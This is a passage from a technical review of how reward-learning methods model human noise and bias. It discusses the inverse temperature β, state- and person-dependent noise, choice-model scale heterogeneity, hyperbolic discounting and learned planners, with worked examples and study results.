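- When people stepped around a coffee spill that the robot didn't know about, the robot with the inferred β almost always kept a safe distance. With either fixed value it came closer to the person and took longer to arrive.
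- When people walked to two known goals and then to an unknown one, all three robots kept similar distances, but the one with the inferred β was several seconds faster.

The robot didn't need to identify why its predictions had failed, because leaving more room was sensible whether the person was avoiding a spill or wandering absent-mindedly. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) later took this interpretation further from rationality by applying β to a neural network that predicts how other cars will move and has no explicit reward function. There, β widens the range of predicted movements when recent predictions have been poor. In one scenario, where a driver unexpectedly makes a U-turn, the wider range let the autonomous car detect a possible collision two seconds earlier.

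### Inferring β and the reward together

Robots that learn what someone wants have a harder problem, because they have to decide whether and how to change the reward when their predictions fail. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) studied a robot arm that people correct by pushing it. Suppose someone pushes the arm away from their body, but the robot's reward has no feature for distance from people. The push also brings the arm closer to the table, which the reward does have a feature for. A standard learner would conclude that the person wants the arm near the table.

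Their method asks how efficient the push was. If the person had wanted only the change in table height, the easiest way to get it would have been to push straight down. The estimate is

β̂ = k / (2·(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where u is the actual push, u* is the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, and k is the number of dimensions of the push. A sideways push that lowers the arm a little is an inefficient way of lowering it, so β̂ is small, and the robot barely changes its reward.

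To find out which values count as small, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to correct a particular feature, then computed β̂ both as if the robot knew about that feature and as if it didn't. The estimates were close to 0 when the robot didn't know about the feature, and significantly higher on average when it did (p = 0.0017).

The extended version, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), also covers full demonstrations. The robot keeps a joint probability distribution over β and the reward weights, which are restricted to vectors of length 1 because β values for different rewards would otherwise not be comparable. It considers 19 weight vectors over three features (efficiency of movement, distance from the table and distance from a laptop) and nine values of β from 0.01 to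 100. When β is close to 0, every reward gives a demonstration about the same probability, so the demonstration barely changes the robot's beliefs about the reward.

Twelve people guided the arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table, with a different instruction in each of four cases:

| What people tried to do | Was the feature in the robot's reward? | Result from one demonstration | Result from all 12 |
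| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | Right weights and high β in 10 of 12 cases | Right weights, β about 1 |
| Keep the cup away from their body | No | No clear weights, lowest β | The same, more strongly |
| The same, from another starting position | No | Sometimes high β on avoiding the laptop | Low β, with avoiding the laptop slightly favored |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear peak | Right weights, fairly high β |

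The top two rows show the method working as intended. In the third, some people's paths kept the cup away from the laptop as well as from their body, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. In the last row, the robot had the right feature but was still unsure after a single demonstration. Its reward summed the distance from the table over the whole path, so the best path dropped to the table immediately, while most people lowered the cup gradually.

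Bobu and colleagues then ran a user study of corrections with 12 participants and four tasks. The robot's model included the feature that needed correcting in only two of the tasks. The experimenters showed participants the desired path, so the true objective was known. They measured regret as the distance between the feature totals of the robot's path and the desired path, which is not quite the same as lost reward.

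When the feature was missing, the robot that estimated β had significantly lower regret than one with a fixed β (p = 0.001), and its weights changed less during learning (p = 0.0025). When the feature was present, the two methods did not differ significantly on either measure. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the estimated β. The robot still didn't learn the missing feature, and the gain came from leaving the other weights alone.

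### Why a low β is ambiguous

In the printer example, leaving the wet floor out of the reward lowered the estimate of β to 1.21. A careless worker who takes the short aisle 77% of the time, whether or not the floor is wet, would produce the same estimate. The researcher should keep the reward and accept the noise if the worker is careless, but add a feature if the worker is careful. The researcher can't tell which to do from β alone, because it measures how often the worker departs from the reward but not where those departures happen.

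A person with a consistent bias would also get a low β, even if their choices weren't random. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which concerns AI systems that learn a reward from people's preferences between outputs, points out that the usual interpretation of β treats every departure from the reward as uniform random noise. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their approach can't distinguish a reward with missing features from a softmax rule that describes the person badly.

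Even in the laboratory, it can be hard to distinguish noise from a wrong reward. In the demonstrations near the table, Bobu and colleagues treat the gradual descent as noise around the right objective. The descent could equally mean that people had a different idea of what keeping a cup close to the table involves, in which case a wrong reward caused part of the low β. The robot reached the intended weights after 12 demonstrations, but the experimenters knew which weights to look for.

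To tell whether β is low, a researcher needs to know what it would be if the reward were right. Bobu and colleagues could find this out because they had told people what to correct. Outside an experiment, a researcher would have to measure the person's noise separately, for example in tasks with known rewards.

The opposite mistake, a high β with a wrong reward, is more worrying because it gives no warning. Bobu and colleagues call this perhaps the biggest limitation of their work. The robot may explain the input fairly well with the features it has, and so mistake a missing feature for slight noise in the person's behavior. The laptop case is a small example with only three features. With a more expressive set of rewards, some reward is more likely to fit any demonstration, so the estimated β rises and the warning disappears. Expanding the set is the obvious way to avoid omissions, but it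 makes those that remain harder to detect.

Bobu and colleagues suggest collecting more, and more varied, input. Each demonstration might fit some wrong reward, but a single wrong reward is less likely to fit them all. This partly worked in their third case, where the demonstrations that ignored the laptop brought β back down. Their evidence comes from simple movements with a few features, so it doesn't show how much variety a large neural reward model would need.

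### Fixed or learned β in current work

Designers still usually fix β in advance. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) reports that most current Bayesian IRL methods require this, and it leaves learning β to future work. Virk and colleagues say that earlier methods for games with softmax players also fix the temperature, and they present their own method as the first statistical framework to recover the reward and the temperature together. *The Missing Coefficients* also learns both.

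But a "fixed" temperature can mean two quite different assumptions. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set the observed expert's temperature to 1, as van der Laan and colleagues do. This doesn't restrict the model, because the rewards can take any size. The choice matters only when they use the reward to plan in a new environment, where they must express the new temperature relative to the old one.

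Bajgar and colleagues, by contrast, start from a prior distribution over the size of rewards, so rescaling the rewards can't simply offset a wrong β. They tested this in small grid worlds with four kinds of simulated expert, ranging from random to optimal, and trained their method on each expert with all four values of β. They measured how much probability the method gave to the best action. With few demonstrations, it did best when β was set too low, which treats the expert as less consistent than they were. Overall, slightly underestimating β was safer than overestimating it. All of these experts followed the softmax rule, so the experiment shows the harm from a wrong β when the rest of the rationality model is right.

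If β is fixed at 1 and the weights are free, a missing feature tends to shrink the weights, so unusually small weights are the same warning sign as a low β. If a norm constraint or a strong prior also keeps the weights from shrinking, the model can't account for the missing feature by predicting more randomness. It can only change the relative weights, which is how the robot with a fixed β learned things that nobody had tried to teach it.

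## Noise that varies with the situation

A single inverse temperature β makes predictions more or less random in every state at once. If β can differ between states, the person can look careless in exactly the states where the reward predicts their choices badly, and careful everywhere else. The amount of error this can hide depends on where β(s) enters the formula. Some models multiply each state's reward by β(s) and add up the results along a route. Others multiply the values of the actions available in a state by β(s).

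### Scaling the reward of each state

Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, gives a route ξ the probability

P(ξ) ∝ exp(Σ β(s)·r(s))

where the sum runs over the states on the route. (Lerner uses costs instead of rewards, which only changes the sign.) The two functions appear only as a product, so no amount of data can separate them. Suppose a walker's possible routes pass through a park, a market and a main road:

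| | Park | Market | Main road |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True reward, with β = 1 everywhere | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Wrong reward | 1 | 4 | −1 |
| β(s) that goes with the wrong reward | 2 | 0.25 | 1 |

The products are the same in both cases, so the predictions are too. But anyone who uses the wrong reward to choose a place for the walker to spend time will pick the market, which is worth half as much as the park. In general, for any reward r′ that has the same sign as r in every state, the noise function

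β′(s) = β(s)·r(s) / r′(s)

is positive and leaves every product unchanged. Watching the walker in a new street layout doesn't help if β(s) stays attached to the same kinds of places, because the products carry over.

Even the signs are uncertain if all the routes have the same number of steps. Adding 2 to every product then adds the same total to every route, so the probabilities don't change. The products become 4, 3 and 1, which any reward that is positive everywhere can reproduce. For example, a reward of 1 for the park, 2 for the market and 3 for the main road fits perfectly with β(s) of 4, 1.5 and 0.33, even though it ranks the three places in reverse order.

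Lerner restricts the two functions by making each a weighted sum of the same features of the state. If φ(s) is the list of features, the exponent is

θ_βᵀ · (Σ φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ) · θ_R

where θ_β holds the weights for rationality and θ_R the weights for reward. The matrix in the middle is symmetric, so swapping the two sets of weights leaves every probability the same. If the features vary independently enough, this restriction helps a great deal, because a product of two weighted sums can be split in only one way, apart from their order and scale. The researcher then has two candidate rewards instead of infinitely many. If every state has a feature of its own, however, the restriction does nothing.

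Lerner acknowledges that with one person the two sets of parameters are "redundant", since nothing identifies which set is the reward. Lerner proposes fitting the model to several people who share a reward. In a small grid world, this method recovered the weights behind simulated behavior. Swapping the weights would have predicted the same behavior, so the recovery must have depended on which weights Lerner allowed or favored beforehand. Lerner also planned tests on recordings of 88 people playing a cooperative cooking game but did not run most of the experiments, so the model has no results on human behavior.

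### Scaling the values of actions

The driver in the earlier route example followed a different kind of model, in which β(s) multiplies the action values within a state:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β(s)·Q(s,a))

With two actions, let ΔQ be the lead of the better one and p the probability that the person takes it. Then log[p/(1 − p)] = β(s)·ΔQ, and so

β(s) = log[p/(1 − p)] / ΔQ

This has a solution with β(s) ≥ 0 whenever 0.5 ≤ p < 1. If the planner is "hard", changing β(s) in one state doesn't affect Q in any other, so the researcher can fit each state separately. Any reward that gives the person's more frequent action a higher Q-value in every state will then fit perfectly.

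More actions make a wrong reward easier to detect. With n actions there are n − 1 independent probabilities, but still only one β(s) per state. The remaining n − 2 have to come from the reward, because β(s) cancels from ratios such as

[log P(a) − log P(b)] / [log P(a) − log P(c)] = [Q(a) − Q(b)] / [Q(a) − Q(c)]

Suppose someone chooses soup 60% of the time, salad 30% and a sandwich 10%. The ratio on the left is 0.39. A reward that spaces the three dishes evenly implies a ratio of 0.5, whatever β(s) is, so it can't fit these choices exactly. But its best fit predicts 62%, 27% and 12%, which is so close that we would need about 900 lunches to favor the right reward by odds of 20 to 1.

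### Which missing features hide best

Suppose the person's true β is constant, the recorded reward puts one option ahead by Δr, and a missing feature changes that lead by Δm. A model without the feature can make up for it by setting

β(s) = β·(1 + Δm/Δr)

This works for every choice in situation s only if Δm/Δr is the same for all of them. The hardest missing features to detect are therefore those that shrink or stretch the differences in recorded reward by a factor that depends only on the situation.

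Consider a customer who chooses between a standard phone contract and a cheaper one, with β = 0.2 per euro. When the cheaper contract is short and saves 10 euros a month, the customer takes it 88% of the time. When it is long and saves the same amount, they take it only 62% of the time. Perhaps long contracts confuse the customer, and β falls to 0.05. Or perhaps long contracts contain unpleasant terms, such as cancellation fees, which the researcher didn't record. The table gives the probability of choosing the long contract under three explanations:

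| Monthly saving | Confusion (β = 0.05) | Terms worth −7.5 euros | Terms worth −75% of the saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 euros | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| 10 euros | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 20 euros | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.73 |

Varying the saving reveals a fixed dislike of the terms. But if bigger discounts come with harsher terms, as they might in a real market, the dislike can look exactly like confusion. The mistake matters when someone uses the inferred reward to compare a long contract that saves 10 euros with a short one that saves 5. A reward that leaves out the terms favors the long contract, even though that contract is worth only 2.5 euros to the customer.

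### People really are noisier in hard situations

Confusion is a reasonable guess, since people make more errors when a choice is hard. Zhu and colleagues' study suggested this, as people played complex games more slowly and less confidently. A model with one β for every situation would be wrong about such people, and that error could itself distort the inferred reward.

As with a single β, more noise and lower stakes have the same effect on choices. In an example from *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), a simulated judge picks the better of two pieces of behavior 90% of the time. Doubling the temperature (1/β) lowers this to 75%, and so would halving the difference in quality. Slow responses don't settle which one is responsible, because people also hesitate between options they like almost equally.

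Harder choices also tend to have features that a researcher might leave out. Long contracts, for example, are harder to read and contain more terms. A model in which β depends on contract length can therefore correctly include an effect of length but give the wrong explanation for it.

Economists who study choices often don't treat the two explanations as distinct. In *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, Hess and Train (2017) define one person's choices as noisier than another's when factors outside the model affect that person more strongly, relative to the factors inside it.

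### Scale and taste in choice modeling

Choice modelers call β the scale and the reward weights tastes. They have long known that only the product of the two affects choices. By the late 1990s, some were arguing that at least part of the apparent variation in taste between people was really variation in scale. Several groups then built models to estimate the two separately. Hess and Rose (2012) argued in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* that this effort was misguided.

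They used a Danish survey in which 2,197 people made 17,020 choices between two travel routes that differed in time and cost. The table compares four of their models. The values in the last two rows are medians calculated from their estimates.

| Model | Parameters | Log-likelihood | Value of an hour saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same tastes and same scale for everyone | 2 | −11,379 | 38 kroner |
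| Same tastes, scale varies | 3 | −10,257 | 9 kroner |
| Tastes vary independently, scale varies | 5 | −9,326 | 26 kroner |
| Tastes vary together, same scale | 5 | −9,327 | 26 kroner |

Letting the scale vary improved the log-likelihood by 1,121 with only one extra parameter, and cut the estimated value of time by more than three quarters. Hess and Rose point out that this model forces everyone to trade time against money at the same rate, so real differences in taste can end up in the scale. The models that let tastes vary improved the log-likelihood by about another 930. Nobody knows the true value of time for these travelers. If it is near 26 kroner, the simplest model overestimated it by a factor of about 1.4, while the model with varying scale underestimated it by a factor of 3 despite fitting much better.

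The last two models are mathematically the same, and the tiny difference in their log-likelihoods comes from simulation error. Both use lognormal distributions, and multiplying independent lognormal tastes by a shared lognormal scale produces lognormal tastes that vary together. Still, one model attributes much of the variation to scale, and the other attributes none.

Hess and Train explain why a more sophisticated model of this kind wouldn't help. Suppose some appliance buyers respond strongly to both rebates and cheap loans, while others dislike borrowing and so prefer rebates. Differences in scale would also make the two responses rise and fall together. If the estimated correlation is 0.3, we can't tell from the data how much each of these causes contributed. In a model where scale is the only allowed source of correlation, the estimated scale reflects all of them.

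In *Scale Heterogeneity and Its Implications for Discrete Choice Analysis*, Davis, Burton and Kragt use two choice experiments to show that the reported weights also change with arbitrary decisions about how to normalize the scale. They identify published papers that overlooked this.

Hess and Rose exempt models that tie the scale to something measured, such as a characteristic of the person or the choice, and models that estimate it from additional data. They still advise care because the measured characteristic may also be related to tastes, as contract length may be.

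### Comparing groups with unequal spread

When β(s) is free and every choice is between two options, behavior shows only which option ranks higher in each situation. Averages are then unreliable, because they depend on the sizes of the differences. Economists have studied a closely related problem in surveys that ask people whether they are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy.

The usual method assumes that happiness follows a bell curve in each group, and that everyone switches answers at the same two points, which researchers can set at 0 and 1. Bond and Lang (2016), in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, give this example:

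| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy | Estimated mean | Estimated spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group A | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Group B | 19% | 53% | 28% | 0.60 | 0.68 |

Group B seems happier on average, but the answers only rank states of happiness, so any order-preserving transformation of the scale describes them equally well. Bond and Lang prove that if the spreads differ at all, some such transformation reverses the ranking of the averages. Two bell curves with different spreads always cross, and here the least happy 13% of group A are better off than the least happy 13% of group B, so a transformation that gives enough weight to misery puts group A ahead. Replacing each value X with −exp(−cX) does this once c exceeds about 1.75. At c = 2, the averages are −0.75 for A and −0.77 for B.

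At c = 1.75, a step from −1 to 0 counts almost six times as much as a step from 0 to 1. The answers can't settle whether that is believable as a claim about happiness. Bond and Lang (2019), in the published version, examined nine prominent areas of happiness research and rejected the conditions under which rankings wouldn't depend on such assumptions. In *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, Kaiser and Vendrik (2020) examined how much the possible reversals matter in practice.

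### Noise that varies between people

Noise is easier to separate from reward when the two depend on different things. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, study people who compare two answers from a language model. In their model, the log-odds of preferring answer 1 are

σ(x)·[r(answer 1) − r(answer 0)]

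where σ(x) plays the role of β and depends on characteristics x of the person judging, such as age or education. The reward depends only on the question and the answer. Comparing two people on the same question gives the ratio of their scales, and comparing two questions for the same person gives the ratio of the reward differences. Only one overall constant remains undetermined, and Liu and colleagues fix it by specifying part of the scale function in advance.

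Liu and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges to the true values under further conditions, including a reward that is linear in known features and a starting point close to the truth. The proof also assumes that everyone has the same reward. If people's rewards differ, the fitted scale can account for the disagreement. Liu and colleagues allow σ(x) to be negative and interpret negative values as non-expert or adversarial behavior. A group that sincerely prefers the answers others dislike could therefore be mistaken for adversaries.

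Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, allow people to differ in more than noise. An earlier method that Beliaev helped develop let expertise depend on both the demonstrator and the state, but it learned a policy and no reward. The newer method gives each demonstrator i a single β and a personal error ε in the reward, which can vary with features of the state. The demonstrator's behavior then depends on

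u_i = β_i·(θ + ε_i)

where θ holds the weights of the shared reward. But for any θ at all, setting ε_i = u_i/β_i − θ reproduces the same behavior. The likelihood therefore doesn't favor any shared reward over another. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that the best θ is not unique, and that nothing in the likelihood prevents a solution in which θ is zero and each person has a separate reward. In the neural-network version, they penalize large personal errors to discourage this. Such a penalty favors a θ near the middle of the demonstrators' apparent rewards, so it can remove errors that differ between people but not one they share.

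They tested reward recovery in a simulated grid world with five demonstrators and 121 combinations of noise and error. Policies trained on the recovered reward performed 30.3% better on average than those from standard IRL. The simulated errors averaged zero across demonstrators, which suits a method that estimates the middle. In more complex tasks, they measured only the learned policies' scores. In two Atari games, policies learned from a combination of human and simulated demonstrations scored 17% higher than those of a leading alternative. These scores measure the game's true reward rather than fit, but they don't show whether the inferred reward was right.

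Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, let β depend on the pair a teacher compares, so that each teacher is reliable in one area and unreliable elsewhere. They set these values by hand for four simulated teachers and measured performance with the true reward. In a simulated walking task, sending each question to a random teacher gave an average score of 259, while always asking the most reliable teacher raised it to 890. In a pole-balancing task, the score rose from 396 to 756, with large differences between runs.

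These results show how valuable it would be to know each teacher's expertise. The algorithm didn't have to infer it, and Daniels-Koch and Freedman's preliminary work suggests that doing so would be hard. Some comparisons also fell outside every teacher's area of expertise, so choosing a better teacher couldn't make them reliable.

### Separate noise for each prompt or comparison

A language model's answers compete only with other answers to the same prompt, which makes noise that depends on the prompt especially hard to identify. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the formula

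P(answer 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r₁ − r₂]/q))

where q is the noise for that prompt. Multiplying q and all the rewards for a prompt by the same number changes nothing, and each prompt can have a different multiplier.

Khorasani and colleagues also use people's ratings of how strongly they prefer one answer. Each rating sets a margin that the difference in reward should exceed, and the model subtracts the margin from that difference before dividing by q. They prove that known margins can determine q if they can't be written as differences between fixed numbers attached to the answers. For example, suppose A beats B by a margin of 1 and B beats C by 1. If A beats C by 2, assigning 2, 1 and 0 to A, B and C gives all three margins, and q remains undetermined. If A beats C by 3, no such numbers exist, and q is determined.

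This proof treats the model's comparison scores as known, and a prompt with only one comparison can never meet its condition. Most prompts in the training data have only one. Khorasani and colleagues therefore fit one neural network that predicts q from features of the prompt, and limit q to between 0.5 and 2. They don't claim that the predicted q measures human noise, and they note that it may capture other errors in the models used to estimate it. They also prove that the best-fitting q can differ between prompts just because answer lengths vary more for some prompts than for others.

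A version that corrects for length beat the standard training method in 68% of comparisons on one set of prompts and 65% on another. But it also used the preference ratings, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of varying noise. Another learned reward model judged the responses, and it isn't an independent measure of what people value.

The most flexible model gives every comparison its own noise, set by β. With an ordinary likelihood and no limits on how β varies between pairs, the loss on a correctly ordered pair would approach 0 as its β grew, and the loss on a wrongly ordered pair could always be reduced to 0.693 by setting its β to 0. The fit would then depend only on how many pairs the reward ordered correctly.

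Hong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, also fit one factor τ per comparison, but with a different loss. They divide the reward difference by τ, multiply the resulting loss by τ, add a penalty or bonus proportional to τ, and keep τ within limits. If people prefer one option with probability p, the best reward difference is

Δr = τ·log[p/(1 − p)]

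The method assigns a large τ to clear preferences and a small τ to ambiguous ones, which exaggerates the difference between them. For example, if τ is limited to between 0.1 and 5 and the penalty is suitable, a 60% preference produces a reward difference of 0.04 and a 95% preference produces a difference of 14.7. The standard formula gives 0.41 and 2.94.

They tested this on three simulated robots, using the true reward to label the pairs. The factors therefore couldn't reflect human error, and instead rose with the true difference in reward. For the robot Ant, about 60% of them reached the upper limit. Because the true reward was available, Hong and colleagues could compare accuracy in predicting preferences with the return that the trained robot earned. These are the results for the robot Hopper:

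| How they chose the settings | Method | Preference accuracy | True return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest return | Standard | 92.1% | 1,325 |
| Highest return | Adaptive | 91.4% | 1,692 |
| Highest accuracy | Standard | 93.2% | 745 |
| Highest accuracy | Adaptive | 93.3% | 1,135 |

The adaptive method earned more in both cases. But with either method, choosing the reward that best predicted preferences reduced the true return, by 44% for the standard method and 33% for the adaptive one. For language models, where no true reward was available, Hong and colleagues used the AI model Claude 2 as the judge.

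## Learned models of bias and planning

A bias model predicts mistakes in a particular direction, so it can make the worse option more likely than the better one, which noise with a positive β cannot do. It can therefore also treat choices as mistakes when they came from a value missing from the reward.

### One act, several explanations

The simplest example is a short-sighted planner, which adds up the rewards of the next few steps and ignores everything later. Suppose someone declines a course that takes 1 unit of effort in each of the next three weeks and brings a benefit in the fourth. If the benefit is worth 5 units to them, they should take the course, but a planner that looks only three weeks ahead would decline because it counts the effort and not the benefit. If the benefit is worth 2, they are right to decline. A model that can adjust both the benefit and the length of foresight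 fits the refusal equally well with either explanation. But enrolling the person would leave them 2 units better off in the first case and 1 unit worse off in the second.

Hyperbolic discounting, the bias used earlier to explain procrastination, divides a reward after a delay of d by 1 + k·d. If k is 1 per day, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 to them now. But they prefer $110 in 31 days, worth $3.44 now, to $100 in 30 days, worth $3.23. When the 30th day arrives, they change their mind and take the $100. Exponential discounting, the usual kind, never produces this reversal, because each extra day of delay shrinks a reward by the same factor.

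Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a planner that combines hyperbolic discounting with false beliefs. It values an action at

EU(s,a,d) = U(s,a) / (1 + k·d) + the expected value of EU(s′,a′,d+1)

where U is the reward, and a softmax rule turns these values into choice probabilities. The planner also needs a prediction of its own next action, a′. A "naive" planner assumes that it will go on weighing rewards as it does now. A "sophisticated" planner predicts correctly that whatever is close at hand later will tempt it then, so it can steer clear. For false beliefs, the model replaces the true state with probabilities, such as a 90% chance that a restaurant is open, and updates them as the person observes more.

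Their main example is a person who walks along the shortest path toward a vegetarian café, then turns into a donut shop on the way. An identical donut shop is closer to where the person started, so the walk is inefficient whether they wanted the café or a donut.

A naive planner can explain it. Suppose a donut is worth 6 on arrival and −2 one step later, while the café is worth 2 on arrival and 8 one step later. The café is worth more in total, 10 against 4, but it is two steps farther along the path. With k = 1, the discounted values are:

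| Steps left to the donut shop | Donut | Café |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.71 | 1.14 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.73 |
| 1 | 2.33 | 2.10 |

The person prefers the café until they are one step from the donut shop. This reversal happens only if the café's later benefit is between about 4 and about 9. Below that range the person wouldn't set out for the café, and above it they would walk past the donuts.

But the person may also have thought the nearer donut shop was closed, in which case they wanted a donut from the start. They may like the second donut shop better. Or they may be careless, in which case the walk is weak evidence of what they want. Someone choosing a restaurant for this person should pick the café if temptation explains the walk, and a donut shop if a false belief does.

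Evans and colleagues found that people used what else they knew to choose between these explanations. In one experiment, participants had already seen the person walk efficiently to the café twice, and knew that the person had accurate information. They rated temptation as the best explanation. In another, 31 participants saw a version of the walk with neither piece of information. They cited false beliefs and preferences more often than temptation, and the model ranked the explanations the same way. Temptation produces this walk only within a narrow range of values, so a Bayesian average over all possible values counts against it.

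In one test, a person took three walks, ending up at a donut shop twice and at a café once, after a long detour around the donut shop. A model without time inconsistency inferred that the person preferred donuts and treated the detour as noise. The full model assigned a probability of 0.59 to a preference for the café, and 54% of 50 participants also inferred this preference. With 50 people, the sampling error is about 7 percentage points, so the human result is compatible with an even split. The model's probability also depends on its prior, and rises if the prior makes high noise less likely.

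These experiments compare the model with human judgment rather than with anyone's true values, because the person in the walks is fictional. People could make the same mistakes as the model, particularly if temptation is plausible both to them and under the model's assumptions. Evans and colleagues themselves call for a better standard.

Knowing the form of the bias doesn't solve the problem either. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) showed that when people discount hyperbolically or in other non-exponential ways, their behavior generally doesn't provide enough information about the reward to identify the correct optimal policy. Earlier results for softmax behavior also left some ambiguity in the reward, but it was harmless under fixed dynamics. For hyperbolic discounters, the ambiguity can change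 what a helper ought to do.

### When a habit looks like a learning bias

A bias parameter can also absorb a different bias. Experiments on learning are a good place to see this, because the experimenter sets the payoffs. Participants repeatedly choose between two symbols that win or lose points with unknown probabilities. The standard model starts each symbol at a value Q of 0, and after an outcome R it updates the chosen symbol:

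Q ← Q + α·(R − Q)

The learning rate α controls how far one outcome moves the estimate. Many researchers have let α differ between outcomes that are better than expected and those that are worse, and found that people learn more from the better ones. *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* (2017) extended this to experiments that also showed participants the outcome of the symbol they rejected. Participants seemed to learn more from outcomes that supported their choice, including bad outcomes for the rejected symbol.

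People also tend to repeat choices regardless of the outcome, and this can look like unequal learning. Suppose wins count as +1 and losses as −1, and someone learns equally from both, with α = 0.5 and β = 2. After one choice, the log-odds of repeating it are +1 if they won and −1 if they lost. A habit that adds 0.5 to the log-odds of the last choice changes these to +1.5 and −0.5. Learning rates of 0.75 for wins and 0.25 for losses produce the same log-odds without any habit.

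Longer sequences can distinguish a habit from unequal learning. A habit builds up regardless of outcomes, whereas unequal learning makes the effect of one outcome depend on earlier ones. But this difference helps only if the model includes both possibilities. In 2018, the psychologist Kentaro Katahira showed with simulations that fitting a model without a habit tends to produce estimates of unequal learning even when there is none.

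In *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, Sugawara and Katahira (2021) reproduced this error and also found the reverse. They simulated learners with no habit and with learning rates of 0.5 for good news and 0.2 for bad news. Fitting a model that assumed equal rates falsely indicated a habit. A hybrid model with both features gave the correct result in each case.

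They then applied the models to their own online experiment and two older datasets. The table shows whether each model found unequal learning:

| Data | No habit in the model | Habit from the last choice only | Habit that builds over several choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 143 people, saw chosen outcome | Yes (p < 0.001) | Yes (p = 0.03) | No (p = 0.59) |
| 143 people, saw both outcomes | Yes (p < 0.001) | Yes (p < 0.001) | No (p = 0.36) |
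| 2017 study, 20 people, saw chosen outcome | Yes (p = 0.03) | No (p = 0.19) | No (p = 0.88) |
| 2017 study, 20 people, saw both outcomes | Yes (p < 0.001) | Yes (p < 0.001) | Yes, but weaker (p = 0.03) |
| 2012 study, 16 people, saw chosen outcome | Yes, toward bad news (p = 0.008) | Yes (p = 0.008) | Yes (p = 0.01) |

The 2017 study had tested a model of habit and rejected it because unequal learning rates fitted better. But that model let habit depend only on the last choice. When Sugawara and Katahira let it depend on earlier choices as well, a model with habit and equal learning rates fitted the same data best. Including an alternative explanation in a comparison is therefore not enough if the version tested is too restrictive to fit well.

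In the 2012 data, however, the estimated habit was close to zero and the bias toward bad news stayed the same size, so accounting for repetition doesn't make every learning bias disappear. The review *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning* also reports that the usual asymmetry appears across contexts and species. This is evidence for a real bias, although a widespread tendency to repeat choices could produce the same pattern without one.

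*Learning From Success or Failure?* (2020) found that a bias toward good news in a gambling task remained after the analysis controlled for repetition, but vanished once the learning rates could change over time. The simpler model with the bias fitted 55 participants better, and the time-varying model without it fitted 54 better, so comparing the fits gives almost no guidance on whether the bias exists.

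In these experiments, the confusion does not affect the payoffs, which are known. In IRL, it could affect the inferred reward, because a person who tends to repeat a choice might do so out of habit or because they like what is familiar. If they like the familiar, that preference belongs in the reward, and a system acting for them should respect it.

### Learning the whole planner

Choosing among known biases requires a researcher to think of the right one. A neural network could instead learn how a person gets from reward to action, whatever their biases are. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They used simulated people whose true rewards they knew, so they could measure both how well the network predicted actions and how accurately it inferred rewards.

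Each task was a 14×14 grid with walls and seven squares that carried a positive or negative reward. The simulated person, or demonstrator, could move in four directions or stay put, and moves sometimes slipped sideways. Shah and colleagues programmed six kinds of demonstrator:

- an optimal one;
- naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters;
- a short-sighted one;
- an overconfident one, who underestimated the chance of slipping;
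- an underconfident one, who overestimated it.

Each demonstrator also had a version with softmax noise, making twelve in total. Each of the twelve produced 8,000 demonstrations, and every demonstration was its complete policy for one grid.

The learned planner was a value iteration network. Value iteration computes how good each square is by repeatedly looking one step further ahead, and the network's layers imitate this calculation but can adjust its details. The network takes a map and a reward as input and returns action probabilities. Gradient descent on the log loss of the demonstrator's actions can fit the network's parameters when the reward is known, the reward when the parameters are fixed, or both together.

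Armstrong and Mindermann proved that fitting an unrestricted planner and a reward to behavior leaves the reward undetermined. Shah and colleagues therefore assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way in similar grids, and added one of two further assumptions.

The first algorithm assumes that the rewards in some tasks are known. It trains the planner on 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards, freezes it, and infers the rewards behind the other 1,000.

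The second algorithm assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal. It first trains the planner on 7,000 simulated demonstrations from an optimal agent. It then freezes the planner and makes a first estimate of the demonstrator's rewards. Finally, it adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit all 8,000 demonstrations. The loss doesn't penalize the planner for moving away from optimality, so the assumption enters only through the starting point.

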